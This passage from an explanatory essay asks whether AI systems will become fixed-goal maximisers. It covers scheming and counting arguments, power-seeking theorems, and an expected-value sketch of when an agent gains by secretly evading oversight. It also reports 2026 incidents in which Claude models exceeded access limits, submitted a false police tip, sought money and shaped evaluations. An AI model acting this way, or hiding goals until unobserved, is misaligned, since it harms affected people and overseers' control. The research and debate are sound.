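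Sohl-Dickstein answers that measurements on small systems have often predicted how large ones behave, so he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Researchers have successfully used the total error of small models to predict that of large ones. It is less certain that they can predict the balance between bias and variance in the same way, because the results from real language models are mixed.

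Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Among all possible systems that change over time, only a vanishingly small share optimise one fixed quantity, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says it supports him, because every useful property takes work. The argument does show that a maximiser is unlikely to arise by chance. But developers already put great effort into making models complete long tasks, so we can infer little from the argument about what their training will produce.

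### Inconsistent errors and steady goals

RobertM's main complaint is that the technical measure differs from what people mean by incoherence. If a very capable model made hardly any errors, and nearly all of that error was variance, its error-incoherence would be close to 1, although most people would call it extremely coherent. A broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score close to 0. A co-author agreed that the word had caused confusion and said the study was, more exactly, about how consistent errors are between samples. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

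Sohl-Dickstein still finds a high score reassuring. He argues that if a model's rare failures vary at random, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to be the same across copies or over time. However, errors can vary while the goal stays the same. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best strategy is to choose at random, so a perfect player whose goal is always to win would look inconsistent to anyone who expected a particular move.

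Error-incoherence could miss runaway behaviour in *BioBlue*'s two-store task. Suppose a model ended half its runs with 1,100 units in the first store and 130 in the second, and the other half with those amounts reversed. Each store would hold 615 units on average, which is the balanced result, so the bias would be zero and the error-incoherence would be 1, the highest possible score for a hot mess. Yet in every run the model would have neglected one store and filled the other as fast as it could. Both studies' findings can therefore be true of the same model, because one set concerns behaviour within a run and the other concerns differences between runs.

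The measure also depends on the target that the answers are compared with. The CoastRunners boat's circling would hardly count as an error if the target were race points, but it would be almost pure bias if the target were finishing the race. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the objective's failure to match what people intended. They think the second part was very small in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in a capable model with a badly chosen objective, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. Their results therefore don't count against the danger of a powerful system that faithfully pursues a flawed reward.

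RobertM adds that the study leaves out models that hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model's errors would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its hidden goal. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would produce no such errors to measure.

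### Whether more intelligence brings a more fixed goal

*BioBlue* compares only two models and doesn't vary their size or skill, so it can't show how either affects maximising behaviour. It does show that a model can slip into one-sided behaviour without being very intelligent, and that this behaviour made the models worse at their tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares models of different sizes, but only by the kinds of errors they make. Its results count against the idea that larger models always fail more consistently, but they don't show that larger models have less stable goals.

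Some critics of the 2023 survey argue that commercial pressure will make models coherent. Developers want models that get things done, which takes both intelligence and coherence, and customers will leave models that lose track of their tasks. Sohl-Dickstein responds that developers aim to reduce the total number of errors, but don't particularly try to make the remaining ones consistent. Both points can be true, since a model that finishes a week of programming must have kept to its task for that week, even if its occasional mistakes are inconsistent.

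But keeping to a task for a week is different from having one goal that never changes. The same model can fix software for one user and plan a holiday for the next, and it may pursue each aim steadily for as long as the task lasts. A paperclip maximiser would treat both jobs as ways to get more paperclips. Training for reliability favours persistence within a task, but neither study found evidence that it also gives models a permanent goal of their own.

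The models in these studies are now out of date. Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and the *BioBlue* project began at a hackathon in January 2025. High scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games in late 2026 suggest that newer models are much better at working towards a goal over many steps. But those games reward reaching a single goal as quickly as possible, so a player never has to recognise that it already has enough of something. *BioBlue*'s code is public and its tasks are short, so researchers could easily test whether current models still go past the target by choosing higher and higher numbers.

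## Whether a dangerous fixed-goal maximiser could still be built

Neither of those studies found a language model with a permanent goal of its own, but a dangerous maximiser could still appear in three ways. Someone could build one on purpose, training could produce one by accident, or a system with no permanent goal could act like a maximiser while it works on a single task. The case for the second depends on a theoretical dispute about overfitting, while the evidence for the third includes several AI models that exceeded limits to finish a task in 2026. All of this bears on whether maximisers are possible and dangerous, but hardly any of it bears on whether they are intelligent.

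### Building one on purpose

People already build fixed-goal maximisers for narrow tasks, such as playing chess. A dangerous one would have to plan about the whole world, and nobody knows how to write a goal like "paperclips" into a large neural network. Rewarding the network for making paperclips might not work either, because it could learn a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

A simpler method is to keep the goal outside the network. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes systems in which a person states an objective in ordinary words, a language model plans how to achieve it, and software carries out the plan and reports the results back to the model. If the software repeated the same instruction for ever, the system would have a fixed goal even though the model inside it did not. Someone could assemble such a system today, but it would probably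 be a poor maximiser, because the model might refuse the instruction, misread it or lose track of it, as the models in *BioBlue* did.

Most people who buy AI systems also have no use for a true maximum. The blogger titotal imagines asking two programs which colour of shopfront will attract the most customers. One reads the research for a few days, runs some experiments and suggests light green. The other spends a year on simulations and finds the best exact shade, which is 2% more appealing than light green. Almost any shop owner would prefer the first program.

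People with extreme aims might choose differently. In one of titotal's scenarios, a dictator rewards a military AI for destroying a gang, then a rebel group, then a country, so it has no reason to hesitate over anything larger. In another, a chief executive ignores the crimes of the AI that runs the company because the share price keeps rising. Neither AI has to start with an unlimited goal, because its owners reward each step towards one.

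### Why training would put one goal in charge

Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, asked why anyone expects training to produce a mind organised around one fixed goal. Such a mind could learn, notice mistakes and change its methods, but it would never apply these general abilities to the goal itself, which would form a wrapper around them. Human minds don't seem to work like this, because people's aims change as they learn. Training rewards useful behaviour, so anyone who expects a wrapper has to explain how it would improve the training score.

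One possible explanation is that a single goal takes less space to store than many separate tricks. A network that plays a thousand games could store a set of tricks for each, or it could store the aim of winning and work out the tricks when it needs them. Storing the aim would be an advantage if one short goal accounted for all the rewards. A chatbot's training rewards many different things, and the only short goal that obviously covers them all is "get a high score". That goal would be worrying, but a network could also do well with a large collection of habits and smaller aims, and nobody has shown that training favours a single goal over such a collection.

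titotal argues that training would actively select against fanatical maximisers. Training improves a network by small changes and stops at something good enough, so it has no tendency to find the best strategy in the world. Suppose an AI that makes red paint tries out new strategies. If it discovers that injuring a security guard produces more red liquid, its owners will notice and delete it. Killing more people would make deletion more certain, until the AI became strong enough to defeat everyone. Between small, concealed crimes and total victory lies what titotal calls "deletion valley", where every strategy ends with the AI's destruction.

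The owners might also switch production to blue paint. An AI with no fixed goal would accept the update, but one that cares only about red paint would lose everything it values. It would therefore have to rebel even if its chances were poor, and it would usually fail. titotal compares this selection to dog breeding, in which people keep the obedient animals.

The argument assumes, as titotal openly states, that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. It also treats the AI as learning mainly by trial and error. Deletion valley stops a search that moves in small steps, as the dead ends do in Lehman and Stanley's maze. A planner that could predict the consequences of its actions could foresee, without trying it, that a small massacre would be punished, and could behave well until it expected to win.

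titotal answers that an AI with a long record of obedience would have acquired firm habits against violence, and that "never kill many people" is a simpler rule than "never kill many people unless you can kill everyone". This is plausible. However, "don't do anything you will be caught doing" is simple too, and it would earn the same rewards throughout training. titotal accepts that training could leave an AI willing to commit crimes that nobody notices. The argument is therefore good evidence that early, clumsy maximisers would be caught, and weaker evidence about an AI that understands how its developers check it.

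### Counting goals and counting overfitted networks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined this last possibility under the name "scheming". A scheming model behaves well in training because doing so helps it gain power later. He imagines a very capable model that knows it is in training and scores highly because it is pursuing some goal, though nobody knows which. His argument is roughly as follows:

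1. A very wide variety of goals would give the model a reason to scheme. Whether it wanted paperclips or digits of pi, it could get more of them later by seeming helpful now.
2. Goals that earn a high score without scheming have to be much more specific.
3. Nobody has a strong reason to think that training favours the goals that don't lead to scheming.
4. People should therefore be quite worried that the model is scheming.

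The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope reply that this kind of counting also wrongly predicts that neural networks will overfit. For example, suppose a network has to label four-digit strings of zeros and ones as true or false. There are 16 strings, and the network has learned the right labels for ten of them. The other six can be labelled in 2⁶, or 64, ways, all of which fit the training data perfectly. Only seven of the 64 get at least five of the six new strings right, so if all 64 were equally likely, the network would have about an 11% chance of doing that well.

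By the same reasoning, a network would have practically no chance of getting 90% of 1,000 new cases right. Real networks regularly do better because training favours some of the solutions that fit the training data, probably the simple ones, as Wilson argues. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer from the number of bad goals how likely training is to produce one.

Carlsmith replies that it would have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had trained a network, but that its absence need not be much evidence about scheming. In Carlsmith's analogy, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing else should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. They then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting the options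 would have failed to predict how he spent his leisure time, but that is little evidence about his taste in food.

He also asks what should replace counting. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and there is no other evidence, most of us would spread our suspicion widely. Belrose and Pope can answer that we are rarely so ignorant about training, and that the result of a count depends on how we divide up the possibilities, since a thousand restaurants could also be counted as three chains.

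Carlsmith is more interested in another version of their objection, which is that networks generalise well because training prefers solutions with a certain property that scheming models lack. He asks what this property is. If it is simplicity, a scheming model might have it, because its goal could be very simple, though he doubts that this favours scheming overall, since a scheming model has to do extra thinking. If the property is behaving the same way on old and new cases, a scheming model might have that too, because it pursues the same goal in both.

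Belrose and Pope need to assume that whatever leads networks to label new cases correctly also leads them to acquire harmless goals. Carlsmith needs to assume that we know too little about what training favours for that knowledge to outweigh the argument that harmful goals outnumber harmless ones.

The CoinRun agent is a problem for both assumptions. It learned the wrong goal even though it hadn't overfitted in the usual sense. But that goal, running to the right, was easy to learn and close to what the designers wanted. It wasn't picked at random from all the goals that fit its training, most of which would be very strange. Evidence about which goals networks learn easily would probably settle more of this dispute than further argument about counting. Carlsmith says that such evidence could quickly outweigh the count.

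The counting argument also assumes a model already pursuing a goal, so it leaves open nostalgebraist's question of why training would produce a goal that never changes. A model could scheme in pursuit of several goals, or of one it would later give up.

### Whether most goals lead to power

A strange goal is dangerous only if pursuing it harms people. The usual reason to expect harm is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to compute digits of pi can both achieve more if they keep running, acquire resources and stop people from changing their goals. Tarsney points out that all three are arguably forms of power.

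He makes the idea precise by imagining an agent with random goals, so that each possible outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose the agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. Being switched off is the favourite of only a quarter of such agents, so three-quarters would prefer to keep running. If they could choose among 99 other outcomes instead of three, 99% would prefer to keep running.

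In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that under certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open (summarised in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026). Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later extended the analysis to goals that an agent learns in training. They argued that an agent with a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is mathematical, not experimental, and it relies on the same set of compatible goals that Belrose and Pope object to counting.

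The philosophers David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow have criticised these arguments. Thorstad contends that the theorems don't show what their supporters want them to show, and in particular don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Gallow finds that random desires do create some biases, such as a bias towards choices that leave more options open later. But he concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to act to promote its own survival. The biases also depend on how the range of possible desires is specified.

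Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that it often fails to predict what an agent will do. Many options can't be ranked by how much power they give unless we know the agent's goal. For example, whether more money or more allies would give an agent more power could depend on what it wants to do. The claim predicts behaviour more reliably when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power. That would let it bring about any outcome it likes, so no other option could serve its goal better, whatever the goal is. The argument therefore applies best to extremely capable systems and much less well to today's.

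An agent that could gain from power also has to consider what it could lose by seeking it. Clark studies this for one kind of power, the ability to avoid being overruled by people. Suppose a goal is worth 100 points to an agent, and there is a 5% chance that people will step in and reduce this to zero. The expected value is 95. A secret plan that cut the chance to 1% would raise the expected value to 99. But if people had a 10% chance of discovering the plan and ending the project, the expected value would fall to about 89, and the agent would do better to accept their oversight. With a 2% chance of discovery, it would be about 97, and the plan would be worthwhile. An agent that is good at avoiding discovery can therefore be dangerous even if a weaker agent with the same goal would be obedient.

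Clark argues that even a correct goal might not remove the incentive. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the total welfare of eight billion people, and a thousand of them have the power to overrule it. Manipulating those thousand would directly affect only one person in eight million, so any harm to them would hardly reduce the total, whereas killing everyone would defeat the agent's goal. This holds only for an agent that simply adds up welfare and is certain that it needs no correction. An agent that expected people to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep their oversight. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such certainty is in practice.

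### A utility function with a limit

A common argument that capable AIs will have unlimited ambition begins with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Inconsistent agents can be exploited, so proponents assume that capable AIs will be consistent, and conclude that these AIs will try to take over everything.

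The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem places almost no restriction on what the utility function is about. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. A trading program could get 1 for making the trade that a law-abiding expert would make and 0 for any other trade. It would be a consistent maximiser with no reason to break the law for profit.

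Two hypothetical paperclip machines must each choose between an ordinary day's production and an attempt to take over the world. The takeover has a 0.1% chance of success. If it fails, people will destroy the machine and everything it has made.

| Utility function | Ordinary production | Attempted takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The number of paperclips ever made | 1 million | 0.1% of 10²⁰, or 10¹⁷ |
| 1 if there are 100 paperclips by 5 pm, otherwise 0 | 0.995 | at most 0.001 |

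A machine with an unlimited goal gambles, because success would be worth so much that even a tiny chance of it outweighs a smaller, certain gain. A machine whose goal is to make a hundred paperclips by five o'clock makes them, and has no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

A limit on utility isn't a complete safeguard. The second machine has a 0.5% chance of failure, and it would take extra precautions if they had no downside. It might resist anyone who tried to switch it off at three o'clock. If a takeover before five were both easy and almost certain to succeed, it could even choose that over ordinary production. In Tarsney's model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and power is still useful for most goals. The second machine is safer because its objective doesn't depend on most of what happens in the world, and it can achieve almost all of that objective without a struggle.

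Designers could also penalise the machine for effort. If every pound it spent lowered its utility by 0.01, no further precaution costing a pound or more would be worthwhile, since the precaution could raise utility by at most 0.005. But the penalty would apply only to costs included in the machine's formula, which might leave out actions such as taking over a neighbour's computer.

Whether developers will choose limited goals depends partly on commercial incentives. A trading firm learns its profit every day but may wait years to find out whether a trade was illegal, so rewarding profit is much easier than rewarding lawful behaviour. But a firm that has to answer for its program's actions has good reason to pay for limits. A training method called MONA puts a time limit on rewards, like the one described earlier, and adds an overseer's opinion of each step. This requires an overseer who can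 recognise a good step.

### Models that worked around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Some models got around limits on what they could reach, and others submitted forms they shouldn't have. The company judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported in July and September. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

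Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so it doesn't show how common they are. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools would reliably catch such actions.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form, falsely suggesting that it might have information. This is hard to explain by a lasting goal, because the model had no apparent use for a murder investigation and would have done something else on a different page. Filling in the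 form makes sense only as a way of completing the task.

The more serious incidents fit the same explanation. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it on. Anthropic found "recklessness", meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It also found that models interpreted evidence in ways that excused what they were doing. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. The model also tried to get money to pay for something it needed.

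Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will seek money even when its goal has nothing to do with money, but here the model sought it for one step of one exercise. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, cooperated with each other or tried to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. When researchers reran part of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An agent with a permanent goal that the attack served would have had less reason to care about permission, unless it was trying to avoid being caught.

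A model whose permanent goal was to score highly on every task would look much the same within a single run. But it would also have reason to influence its future tasks or keep itself running after the exercise ended, and Anthropic reports no attempts to do either. This evidence is limited because a model hiding a goal might avoid any action that would reveal it, and because Anthropic was investigating its own product. The company also admits that it at first relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It has since given METR access to investigate independently.

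Not all of these actions were rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

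Some experiments suggest that models can have aims that conflict with their instructions. In a set of case studies, Anthropic describes models that protected another model, tried to shape an evaluation or steered a human colleague. But a motive that appears in one constructed scenario isn't necessarily a lasting goal. To show that it is, researchers would have to find the same model pursuing the same aim across many unrelated situations, even when that meant doing worse at its tasks.

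### How much of the danger needs an unlimited goal

Many kinds of harm require only a capable system, access to something important and a bad objective or method. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an extreme case in which a much more powerful model with similar habits is told to solve the climate crisis and considers eliminating the people who cause it. The model wouldn't need a goal that lasted beyond the task. Ordinary accidents could also add up. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day and took a seriously harmful shortcut in one in a million, they would cause about ten such incidents a day.

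People can usually respond to this kind of harm by stopping the task, repairing the damage and changing the model, as Anthropic did when it cut off internet access. An agent with an unlimited and lasting goal would be worse in three ways. It would never have enough, so it would never leave people alone. It might gamble on a small chance of an enormous gain. And it would have a reason to oppose every correction to its goal, including those made between tasks. The story of a machine turning the whole world into paperclips depends on all of this, and on the machine having a realistic chance of defeating everyone who tries to stop it.

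Very large tasks fall between the accidents and the paperclips. An agent told to win a war or to make one company dominate its market could have good reason to gather resources and resist interruption for years. Its goal would have an end, but people might lose control long before the agent reached it. The danger grows with the size of the task, the time allowed and the agent's ability, and the people who assign the task choose the first two. An agent booking a holiday may be willing to break rules, as the models of 2026 sometimes were, but taking over the world would hardly help it make the booking.
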